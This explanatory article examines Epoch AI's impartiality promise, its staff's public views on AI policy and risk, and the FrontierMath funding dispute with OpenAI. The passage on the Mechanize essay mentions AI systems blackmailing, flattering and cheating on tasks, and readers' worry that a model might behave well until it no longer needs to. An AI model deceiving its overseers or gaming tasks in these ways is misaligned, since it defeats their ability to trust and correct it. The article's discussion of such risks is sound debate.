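# Epoch AI's claim to impartiality and the public views of its staff on AI policy

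## What is Epoch AI, and what does it promise when it calls itself impartial?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco that collects data on artificial intelligence, tests AI models and forecasts where the technology is heading. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher with a background in mathematics and computer science, co-founded it in 2022 and has led it since. He was first its director, and Epoch AI's staff profile *Jaime Sevilla* now gives his title as chief executive. Epoch calls itself impartial in the fairly narrow sense that the organisation takes no position on AI policy or on whether AI progress is good, though its staff may.

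The promise matters because of who reads Epoch. Epoch developed close to the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and forum writers who work mainly on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. People in this community worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and many are therefore wary of work that advances capabilities (what AI systems can do). But AI companies, investors and governments read Epoch too, and good measurements of AI progress are useful both to people who want to slow it and to people who want to speed it up.

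### From volunteers to a staff of 21

In 2020 Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen and was surprised to find nobody systematically tracking the field's trends. He and a friend, Pablo Villalobos, spent their spare time going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data had gone into each important model, according to Henshall's TIME profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (2024). Sevilla then paused the doctorate and called for volunteers, who started work in 2021 and published their findings on more than 100 models in early 2022. The findings drew enough attention that Sevilla went looking for donors, and Epoch became an organisation that April, with a founding team of seven. Sevilla later gave the same motive in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on existential risk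 from AI. He said Epoch grew out of frustration that OpenAI had published one post on computing trends in 2018 and hardly anyone had followed it up.

Epoch AI's work now extends beyond that first dataset. Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff, $5 million in spending and 13 commissioned research projects and consultations for 2025. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips, computing clusters and data centres, the last based partly on satellite images and building permits. It writes benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the best known of which is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. It tests new models on its own and other people's benchmarks and combines the scores into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also makes forecasts by extending trends, as in a 2025 report on whether AI could keep growing at its current pace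 until 2030, and by building economic models of automation.

Some of Epoch's work bears on current political arguments. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, a digest of Epoch's recent output, listed trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026). A month later, the digest reported that a model with freely downloadable weights had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). These findings could be used to argue for tighter export controls or limits on open models, but Epoch's writers draw neither conclusion in the digest.

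### The rules as Epoch states them

Sevilla set out the promise at length in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025). Most of it reappears, often word for word, in the questions and answers on Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists donors and clients up to October 2026. Epoch AI's "About" page, *Making sense of AI*, includes a shorter version among the organisation's commitments.

Epoch AI's plainest rule concerns politics. It says that it does not lobby or advocate for specific policies, and that it "does not make policy recommendations". The rule still allows it to inform governments. Epoch regards this as part of its mission, so that governments can "enact wiser policies". In 2025 its staff briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, congressional staff on Capitol Hill, and the British government's AI directorate.

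Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral" on AI progress. It says this is partly because its staff, like people in AI generally, disagree about whether advancing the technology will be good for the world. Any institutional position would conflict with the views of some staff.

Epoch's wording on its staff's freedom to speak has changed. In June 2025 Sevilla wrote that staff members "are encouraged to offer their personal opinions", and that Epoch "won't outright make official policy recommendations". The current FAQ omits the sentence about encouragement. It also drops the words "outright" and "official", which had left some room for recommendations, so that rule is now stricter. In the FAQ, Epoch still acknowledges that its staff have "their own (diverse) opinions on how AI should be handled", and does not tell them to keep those opinions to themselves.

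The "About" page goes further than the FAQ. Under the heading "Stay impartial", Epoch AI writes: "We study facts without an agenda." It is much harder for an outsider to check whether an organisation has an agenda than whether it lobbies. Epoch is open about preferring some research questions to others, and Sevilla wrote in 2025 of an "opinionated view on what questions are most important to work on". The two statements can both be true if "agenda" means a preferred answer. Epoch would then be claiming impartiality about its findings but not about its choice of questions, and a research group's choice of questions can matter a good deal in a policy debate.

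### Where the line falls: compute thresholds

Epoch illustrates its rule with one example, the compute thresholds that several governments have used to try to decide which AI models need oversight. Compute here means the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as posing possible "systemic risks", and President Biden's 2023 executive order put extra requirements on models above 10²⁶.

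By its own account, Epoch AI is allowed to estimate how many developers such a rule would cover and to point out that keeping the scope narrow will mean raising the threshold, but not to recommend the rule, a different threshold, or no rule.

Six days before Sevilla's statement, Epoch had published a study of almost exactly this kind, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from trends in investment, the price of computing power and the length of training. They then assumed that other models would be spread out below that maximum roughly as they had been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay near the front. They also projected the number of notable models per year, drew samples and counted how many passed each threshold. The first model they put above 10²⁶ FLOP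 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. In the middle scenario, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large, with the cautious scenario giving 61 for 2030 and the aggressive one 528.

The researchers concluded from this that any rule with a fixed threshold "would need to cope with a large number of qualifying models", or else the threshold would have to rise. This conditional statement is consistent with Epoch's promise of impartiality, because a supporter of strict regulation can accept it and answer that covering 200 models is fine.

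Still, it carries some weight in the policy argument. A count of models measures how far a rule reaches and how much work it would make for regulators. It leaves out what catching those models might prevent, which is much harder to estimate, so a reader with only the count sees the burden of a broad rule and none of the benefits. The work also drew on staff judgement. Thirteen Epoch employees gave their own forecasts of two of the inputs, and the researchers were somewhat reassured that the scenarios roughly matched the average. None of this breaks the promise as Epoch words it, but "no recommendations" restricts only the last step of an argument, and the earlier steps can have a good deal of influence.

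Sevilla speaks openly about that influence. In his conversation with Filan he called policymaking a "really important lever" for Epoch's work. He said he had "a big suspicion" that the drafters of the Biden order had looked at Epoch's data before settling on 10²⁶, a level that no model had yet reached but that companies might soon attempt, though he did not know how they had picked the number. Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders and by then at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, told Henshall that the database had been invaluable to policymakers working on such thresholds. Heim was not a disinterested source, since he was still affiliated with Epoch.

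### Which projects qualify

Under Sevilla's rule for neutrality on AI progress, Epoch will take on work that advances or slows AI as long as the "primary purpose" is to advance public understanding. He conceded that many Epoch projects may help advance AI, including the mathematics benchmark built with OpenAI, the studies of what might hold back further growth, and the research on scaling laws (the regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs).

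This is a test of intention. A project that sped AI up considerably would pass if Epoch took it on to inform the public, while a project meant mainly to slow AI down would fail even if it had little effect. People who care chiefly about consequences will find this odd. The test is also hard for outsiders to apply, because a client who pays for a project may have different purposes from Epoch's.

When choosing partners, Epoch asks more concretely whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether the work will deepen Epoch's own understanding, whether the results will be public, and whether the partner has something to teach it. It also asks whether the price is at least what a commercial consultant would charge, so that it does not subsidise clients by accident. In the current FAQ, Epoch also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, a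 question that was not on the list in June 2025. It allows exceptions on publicity, mainly for governments that want advice on sensitive subjects. These criteria can also give Epoch reasons to hesitate. In 2025 Sevilla was weighing whether to evaluate models for AI companies before release, and worried that confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch from sharing what it learned.

### Signed commentary

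Most of the opinion published under Epoch's name appears in *Gradient Updates*, a weekly newsletter. Erdil (2024), in *Announcing Gradient Updates*, introduced it in December 2024 as less formal than a paper and more substantial than a news brief. Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, wrote most of it at first, and the opening issue dealt with American export controls on chips for China, one of the most political subjects in AI. The announcement included no statement about whose views the newsletter would carry, but a notice now at the head of Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* explains that the posts, unlike formal reports and papers, "reflect the views of their authors" and do not necessarily have Epoch's endorsement.

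So "Congress should raise the threshold" would break Epoch's promise in a report but not in a signed newsletter post. The distinction is clear enough in principle, and newspapers have long made a similar one. But it is hard for a reader to apply when they see a chart with Epoch's logo on social media, and in 2025 Epoch published 40 issues of the newsletter compared with 14 reports and papers. Sevilla, who runs Epoch, also writes for the newsletter, including issues from 2026 about the profitability of AI companies and a possible shortage of computing power. In those issues, the disclaimer has to separate Epoch's views from his.

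### How the self-description changed

Epoch described itself differently in its 2022 launch post. It wrote that it "works to support AI strategy and improve forecasts" about transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. It named Rethink Priorities and the foundation Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, as close collaborators. Rethink Priorities' AI governance team worked with Epoch, and Rethink Priorities was also Epoch's legal home until early 2025. A footnote referred readers to an essay on why the speed of AI's takeoff matters for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Heim's biography in the post described his job as drawing out policy implications "for the AI governance community".

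Epoch AI similarly wrote in the online summary of its *2022 impact report* that it wanted "to enable better governance during this economic transition", in part by studying which levers could influence AI progress. Its *2023 Impact Report* claimed "a direct impact on government policies" and listed among its publications "Please Report your Compute", which argued that developers should be open about how much computing power they use. The piece doesn't propose a law, but it does make a recommendation to companies, and Epoch counted it as one of its own research outputs.

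Around the same period, Epoch AI's list of commitments to its work did not mention impartiality. The list is on an undated team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, at the web address Sevilla was still giving out in October 2024. It includes being useful to "policymakers, scientists and institutions working to ensure positive outcomes for AI". The current "About" page keeps the phrase about positive outcomes but widens the audience to anyone pursuing them, "from governments to entrepreneurs", and adds the commitment to stay impartial.

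In June 2025, Sevilla denied that Epoch was an AI developer, a policy think tank or an incubator for companies. By 2026, Epoch AI's *For press* page described it as a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit". The *About* page now says that Epoch "was founded" to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective". The founders may have intended that, but neither the launch post nor the summary of the first impact report contains the word "neutral" or any promise to refrain from recommending policy.

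Many readers understandably took Epoch for a safety organisation, because it used the safety community's vocabulary, had some of that community's best-known institutions as partners, and said it wanted to improve governance. But in its early documents Epoch never committed to reducing existential risk or slowing AI down, and the word "transformative" describes the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good. People could therefore have endorsed the launch post whether they thought AI was dangerous or beneficial.

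Some of the founders evidently did hold different views, or came to. Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, and Tamay Besiroglu left in 2025 with three other employees to start Mechanize, which builds training data for automating work. Sevilla cited both departures as natural for a staff with such different beliefs. The wording may have changed because Epoch's leaders changed their minds, or because they were belatedly writing down what had always been the practice. The documents are consistent with either explanation.

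## What have Epoch's director and researchers said about AI policy in their own names?

Epoch's rule lets its staff say what they like about AI policy, and some have said a lot. The most widely discussed statements came from Sevilla and from three researchers who left in spring 2025 to found Mechanize, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. All four worry less about AI overthrowing humanity than most of the AI safety community does, and Sevilla and Barnett have both said they want AI sooner.

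The staff who have spoken publicly are probably not a fair sample of Epoch. Sevilla wrote in early 2025 that the organisation had "a mixture of people very worried and skeptical of risk", that the more outspoken ones tended to be the sceptics, and that nobody there dismissed the risk altogether.

It is also hard to tell from a person's forecast which policies they favour. Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Epoch's advisers, both expect AI to advance quickly by Epoch's standards, but Barnett wants to speed up its development and Kokotajlo's organisation wants to pause it.

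### Jaime Sevilla

In April 2025, as Epoch's director, Sevilla posted a "full state dump" of his beliefs about AI risk on X. His median forecast for nearly full automation of society was 2045, and he expected very significant benefits by 2030. He put the chance that AI ends up "net bad for humans" at 15%. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, and worried more about concentrated power and "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI systems take over more of the important work. He also doubted that anyone would achieve alignment "in a robust way".

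In the same list, he said he wanted AI treated as a general-purpose technology with many developers, and he opposed export controls and anything else that treats AI as military technology. On net, he supported faster development, "so we can benefit earlier from it".

Sevilla objected to export controls because he thought they would lead to a world in which a small group of people holds a strategic technology. His objection did not depend on the controls failing. Epoch AI's newsletter issue *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes American controls on chipmaking equipment as a real constraint, because they make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale that leading models need. Supporters of controls can answer Sevilla that such a constraint preserves a lead, which Western developers could use to work on safety.

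He has been fairly open about how he got here. Sevilla co-founded Epoch partly to get evidence about AI risk, and he says he still takes the risk seriously. In his comments from early 2025 he said he had drifted towards scepticism over the previous two years. He put this down to society's reaction to AI, his own part in several risk evaluations, and AI unfolding more gradually than he had expected a decade earlier. At that point he wanted only "slightly faster" development and felt "very nervous" about it, since he regarded his beliefs as brittle. (He also wrote that he would prefer development to be "less distributed", which contradicts both his April list and the worry about concentration he had just expressed. It was probably a slip.)

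All this predates the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a slower pace of improvement, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. He wanted the extra time for work on preventing harm. Sevilla's list dates from 2025, so it isn't a response to that proposal. But if gradual progress was one of his reasons for becoming more sceptical, faster progress ought to weigh against that scepticism.

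### The dispute over a hundred-year delay

In the discussion around his April posts, Sevilla said he would refuse to wait 100 years to cut the risk of AI being ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably die first. If the wait cut the risk by a factor of 100, he would "consider it seriously". He added that he did not think humanity faced this choice or was likely to.

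His numbers are odd. The deal he refuses removes 14 percentage points of risk. A hundredfold cut, from 15% to 0.15%, would remove 14.85 points, only about 6% more. Someone comparing expected outcomes would rarely go from refusing a deal to seriously considering it over so small a difference. He may have been thinking in ratios or picking numbers quickly.

Still, the second answer suggests that Sevilla gives some weight to people not yet born. Under either deal, nearly everyone alive today would die before AI arrived, so they would escape its dangers and miss its benefits. The risk at the end of the wait matters almost entirely to people born later. If Sevilla cared only about the living, he would find the better deal no more attractive than the worse one.

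Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, called Sevilla's general support for faster AI development unjustified even at a one-in-a-million probability of doom, "unless you assign ~zero value to people who are not yet born". If ten quadrillion people could live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive now. Dickens said he felt bad about singling out Sevilla, who had been unusually honest about his motives.

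This argument also assumes that faster development raises the probability of doom by at least that one in a million, which Dickens would find obvious and Sevilla might not, and that the harm is permanent. Sevilla's 15% covers any outcome that is net bad for humans, and some of those outcomes could be bad for a century without ruining the rest of humanity's future.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether Dickens was assuming total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. Nanda cares about humanity's future but rejects views on which present concerns "round down to zero". He also believed that Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce existential risk, though this was not his only motive, and that their differences were mostly about facts.

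Another commenter disagreed with Nanda about the motive. This commenter cited Sevilla's refusal to endanger people alive today, including his family, just to make a disastrous long-term outcome slightly less likely, and concluded that existential risk hardly affected his choices. Others replied that people can hold several values at once, and that many in the safety community consider gradual disempowerment, which worries Sevilla, an existential risk.

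Nanda's point is a good answer to the one-in-a-million case. It helps less with Sevilla's own example, because 14 percentage points is not a small decrease. A person who turns that down has to give later generations much less weight than people living now. Many people do, but this is a substantive moral position that most longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) would reject.

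Sevilla wrote in a reply to the forecaster Eli Lifland that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that for some older relatives it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. A commenter called Jason compared work on AI to public office, saying a politician should not give a law's effect on their own mother more weight than its effect on other constituents. Someone replied that nothing Epoch does could plausibly help Sevilla's relatives in particular, since they would gain or lose along with everyone else. Jason responded that age groups have different interests, and that people over about 50 might rationally accept more risk to get AI early.

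Jeff Kaufman, another participant, doubted that many effective altruists expect people to care equally about loved ones and strangers. Sevilla said that wanting faster AI for his family's sake was different from working at Epoch for selfish reasons. He had had chances to join major AI companies but stayed at Epoch because he thought its work did more good.

### Ege Erdil's forecasts

Erdil has written and spoken more about when AI will transform the economy than about what governments should do. Even in his first newsletter issue, on American export controls, he addressed a factual question: how the controls had affected Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy AI. His next issue, a week later, was about why leading language models had become smaller.

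In March 2025, while Erdil and Barnett still worked at Epoch, the organisation's podcast released *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025), a long conversation between them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In the transcript, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett says that Erdil had the most conservative forecasts at Epoch and that his own were close to the most aggressive. Erdil's median date for American economic growth above 5% a year was 2055 to 2060, according to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Both men criticised the assumption that AI must end in either utopia or extinction.

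Erdil made his fullest argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published in Epoch's newsletter on 26 April 2025, after the launch of Mechanize. He estimated that it would take about 20 years for AI to be able to do all remote work, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten. He noted that many others at Epoch expected it sooner.

Jobs that people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion a year in American wages. Erdil scaled this up to the whole world, adjusting for countries with fewer such jobs, and got roughly $20 trillion. He treated that as the annual revenue the AI industry would be earning if it had automated all remote work, then extrapolated the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia to see when it would reach that level. At a constant growth rate, it would take seven or eight years. If Nvidia kept adding the same amount of revenue each quarter, as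 it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

He claimed that the 30% figure didn't matter much, because any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades. That seems too strong, since the long forecast depends on a fairly sharp slowdown. Eight more doublings at one a year would take eight years, and if growth slowed by only 10% per doubling, they would take about twelve.

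The other main part of Erdil's case is scepticism about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems automate AI research and keep improving themselves on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so that progress accelerates dramatically. He thought that research was messier than people imagine and that shortages of computing power and real-world data would stop the process. He expected rapid growth to come later, as AI automated much of the economy and the proceeds paid for more chips. He conceded that his arguments against the singularity were "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration of this kind, lasting at least a few months, within a decade.

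Besiroglu and Erdil made a similar case in a three-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, stressing physical skills and the experiments that science and engineering require. One listener thought these obstacles were real but nowhere near enough to justify expecting a wait of 25 years or more, and suspected that long forecasts were convenient for people who wanted to build automation. Outsiders cannot test this suspicion, and a similar one could be raised about almost anyone who works in AI, including people whose careers depend on the danger being near.

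By November 2026 Erdil was at Google DeepMind and his estimates had changed. In a discussion with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The definitions aren't identical to those in his 2025 article, but the change is large, because the probability is similar or higher and the period is less than a third as long.

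In the same conversation, Erdil said he thought it was too early to pause AI. Patel headed the episode with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", which sums up one argument for waiting. The strongest objection is that a pause might be very hard to arrange by the time the public understands the danger, and Erdil himself put the chance that AI takes off within three years at up to one in five. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society lacks a workable plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may prove necessary.

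### Matthew Barnett on regulation

Barnett has been more direct about policy. In a list of his views posted around 2024, while he was a researcher at Epoch, he argued that society tends to regulate new technologies too heavily. He found it hard to name one that was clearly underregulated. Since he expected governments to respond strongly to AI anyway, he thought campaigning for more rules would probably push regulation further past the right level. A critic named synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as obvious counterexamples. The critic added that AI companies needed strict security rules even if alignment turned out to be easy, because a foreign power could steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research.

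This objection is stronger than it may look. A historical tendency to overregulate is evidence about the average technology, but the case for regulating AI is that its worst outcomes are unusually large and hard to reverse. The two sides disagree about whether that average applies to AI.

Barnett was optimistic about AI itself partly because he thought GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour was real evidence that alignment generalises well. He also thought people could use each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable one. The same critic cited an experiment in which weaker models supervised stronger ones in this kind of chain, and reported that the chain gave no benefit on the task closest to training a chatbot, though it helped with chess puzzles.

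Barnett also doubted that any single AI would become strong enough to seize power. He expected even unaligned systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, who would gain from it. A later commenter on Mechanize made a strong objection to this sort of argument. Trade protects people while they have something to offer, but once AI can do all useful work, human labour is worthless, while human land and capital are still worth taking. For much the same reason, humans do not generally trade with other species. Barnett could answer that laws and institutions protect many people who produce nothing, such as pensioners, but this protection would depend on AI systems continuing to accept those institutions when they no longer have to.

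Like Sevilla, Barnett gave extra weight to people alive today, and he mentioned curing ageing as a benefit worth having soon. He wouldn't raise the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points to cure ageing, but under more realistic conditions he preferred acceleration to delay.

After leaving Epoch, Barnett wrote that he still considered himself an effective altruist in the senses that mattered to him. A prominent member of the movement had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI company. He said such reactions resembled those of a cult, and that opposition to faster AI had become a "sacred" value for much of the community.

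### The Mechanize essay

Besiroglu's views on existential risk are clearest in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay he signed with his two co-founders in November 2025, about seven months after they left. It attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence and makes no predictions that anyone could check against today's systems.

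Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but also left them with a taste for ice cream. The essay rejects the comparison because evolution can alter only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so it has much finer control and resembles a person's upbringing more than the evolution of a species. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

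In the essay, Barnett and colleagues also deny that humanity gets only one attempt at making superintelligence safe. They expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which the systems are about as hard to control as a company like Microsoft, which can resist being shut down but cannot conquer the world. They think engineers would find and fix faults during this stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

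Readers raised two good objections. The first was that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems. A model that could recognise what its trainers wanted could behave well until it no longer needed to, in which case a good record in the middle stage would be weak evidence about later behaviour. The essay answers that one could suspect a colleague who brings in biscuits of the same thing. But people have long experience with colleagues and none with superintelligent AI.

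The second objection is to the essay's claim that the bad behaviour seen so far, such as blackmail and antisemitism, looks human rather than alien. One reader pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be very dangerous. This damages the essay's argument more than the essay seems to acknowledge, because the risk remains even if the claim is true.

The essay says very little about policy. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas are a poor basis for it, and that the most plausible future risks are faults like those already seen in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tasks.

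### Advisers and current staff

Kokotajlo holds nearly the opposite position. In March 2026, Epoch AI listed him as a research adviser and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as strategy adviser. In November 2026, Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. Unless companies slow down substantially, he expects humans to lose control to misaligned systems within a couple of years.

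His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development should resume as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The plan's weak point is its first step, because a country that pauses before it has a deal gives up some of its lead, and perhaps some of its bargaining power, to send a signal that the other side may not believe.

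Advisers don't speak for Epoch, and an organisation can seek advice from people it disagrees with. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Epoch and left to start Apollo Research. His choice to work on AI safety is consistent with greater concern about risk than the Mechanize founders have, but it doesn't establish which policies he supports.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher who leads Epoch's insights team, is the best recent example among current staff. Lambert (2026) interviewed him in September 2026 for *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Denain did not think the figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic were strong evidence of an imminent takeoff. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, had been doubling every month, but even that might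 partly reflect a switch from ChatGPT, which the figure did not count.

Denain also doubted that the companies had private evidence that would justify much greater alarm. But he told Lambert that the public evidence already made AI-accelerated research worth tracking closely, and he described himself as very uncertain about existential risk. These views, which are more forecast than advocacy, put him somewhere between Erdil in 2025 and Kokotajlo.

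The signed newsletter pieces from the summer of 2026 are similar, at least in subject. Epoch AI published issues by Denain, Anson Ho, Alexander Barry and others on how to break AI research into measurable tasks, whether the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model were overhyped, and whether people should have foreseen an accidental hack by OpenAI. Phil Trammell and Ho wrote about who would control capital after AGI, which is close to Sevilla's old worry about how ordinary humans will keep their wealth.

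## Does Epoch's work speed up AI development?

In early 2025, before the Mechanize founders left, Jonathan Claybrough posted a worried question about Epoch on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the AI safety community write. Claybrough thought Epoch was doing a lot to accelerate AI by telling investors and policymakers that AI was a huge economic deal, pointing out which bottlenecks developers should work around, and building benchmarks for them to optimise for. If nobody yet knows how to align AGI, as many of the forum's readers believe, such work makes a catastrophe more likely.

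Sevilla conceded part of this in his reply. He wrote that Epoch was willing to make some trade-offs for its mission, and gave FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training as examples of work that might "plausibly speed up AI development". He did not estimate the size of the effect.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath began as a pilot paid for by Nat Friedman, a technology investor. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise for a set of 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

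More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark, for roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors, to prevent leaks. Many did not know that an AI company was paying. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models scored below 2%. At least one news article explained that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

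On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25%. About seven hours earlier, Epoch had added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The line did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers. Both facts became public in January 2025, after a contractor on the project, writing as meemi, published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which complained about the secrecy.

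Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In its fuller statement, Epoch added that the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company. That June, Sevilla wrote that only contributors who explicitly asked had learned of the OpenAI funding. The contract explains Epoch's public silence, but not why so many contributors knew nothing about the sponsor.

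There was also some confusion about the holdout set, problems that Epoch was keeping back to check OpenAI's scores. Besiroglu described it as "unseen-by-OpenAI". Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that the set was still in development, and Epoch's statement confirmed this. OpenAI would receive the 50 questions in it, but not the solutions. So there was no finished holdout set to check o3's 25% against when OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that OpenAI had also run that test itself, without Epoch's involvement.

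#### What OpenAI could do with the problems

Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Several readers thought this missed the main danger. A company that has both the problems and the answers can test small experimental models and half-trained versions of large ones as often as it likes, and keep the changes that raise the score. If Epoch held the answers and graded only finished models, the company would get much less feedback.

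Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". This is believable because work on the benchmark started only around September 2024. His assurance does not cover later models.

FrontierMath was also rather poorly suited to this kind of tuning at first. A model that solves 2% of 300 problems has solved six, and chance alone could easily make that four or eight, so a researcher would struggle to tell whether a small change had helped. The benchmark became more informative as scores rose, but many of the problems were faulty, so anyone who had tuned a model to the original answers would have tuned it partly to mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems then in the full set and removed another 12, or 42% in all, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

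Some evidence on memorisation comes from Tier 4, an extra set of research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned. OpenAI had exclusive access to 28 of these and their solutions, and Epoch held out another 20. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is a fair reading, though the gap suggests the held-out problems were easier for the model, which could hide a small advantage on the 28. The comparison also can't settle the readers' main worry, because if FrontierMath had helped OpenAI find a better training method, scores would have gone up on both groups.

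The results of OpenAI's competitors are more reassuring. OpenAI was the only company with access to the problems, yet by the summer of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected Tier 4, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10% at the start of the year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A developer evidently did not need the answers to make fast progress, and having them did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. Still, a famous public scoreboard may have pushed every company to work harder on mathematics.

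#### What would have happened without Epoch

OpenAI could have hired mathematicians directly, and could easily have afforded to. One reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which may be too high because the estimate assumed about 1,000 problems. Finding enough willing experts might have been harder. In a follow-up to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, meemi observed that many people will accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would for a project commissioned by OpenAI, and said that some contributors would definitely have declined if they had known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch's reputation therefore probably had some value to OpenAI, and this is the strongest reason to think that FrontierMath gave the company something it would not have had otherwise.

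#### New promises and new contracts

Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June, Sevilla added that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing the problems or by selling access to any company that wanted it.

Epoch AI has continued to work with OpenAI. For 2026, its client list includes an audit of the FrontierMath data and a verifier for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems that Epoch launched in July. A verifier is a program that checks proposed solutions. In principle, it could be more useful to a developer than a list of answers, because it can grade any number of attempts automatically, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) depends on automatic grading.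 The list gives only the project's name, so it is unclear what OpenAI may do with the verifier. But Epoch has at least disclosed this contract while the work is recent.

A newer benchmark largely avoids the problem of unequal access. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures from a public website, all open in August 2026, and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 a problem, and the other four models solved none. OpenAI couldn't have had the answers beforehand, because nobody had them. Developers can still treat the benchmark, which measures progress on real research, as a target.

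### Research on the limits to growth

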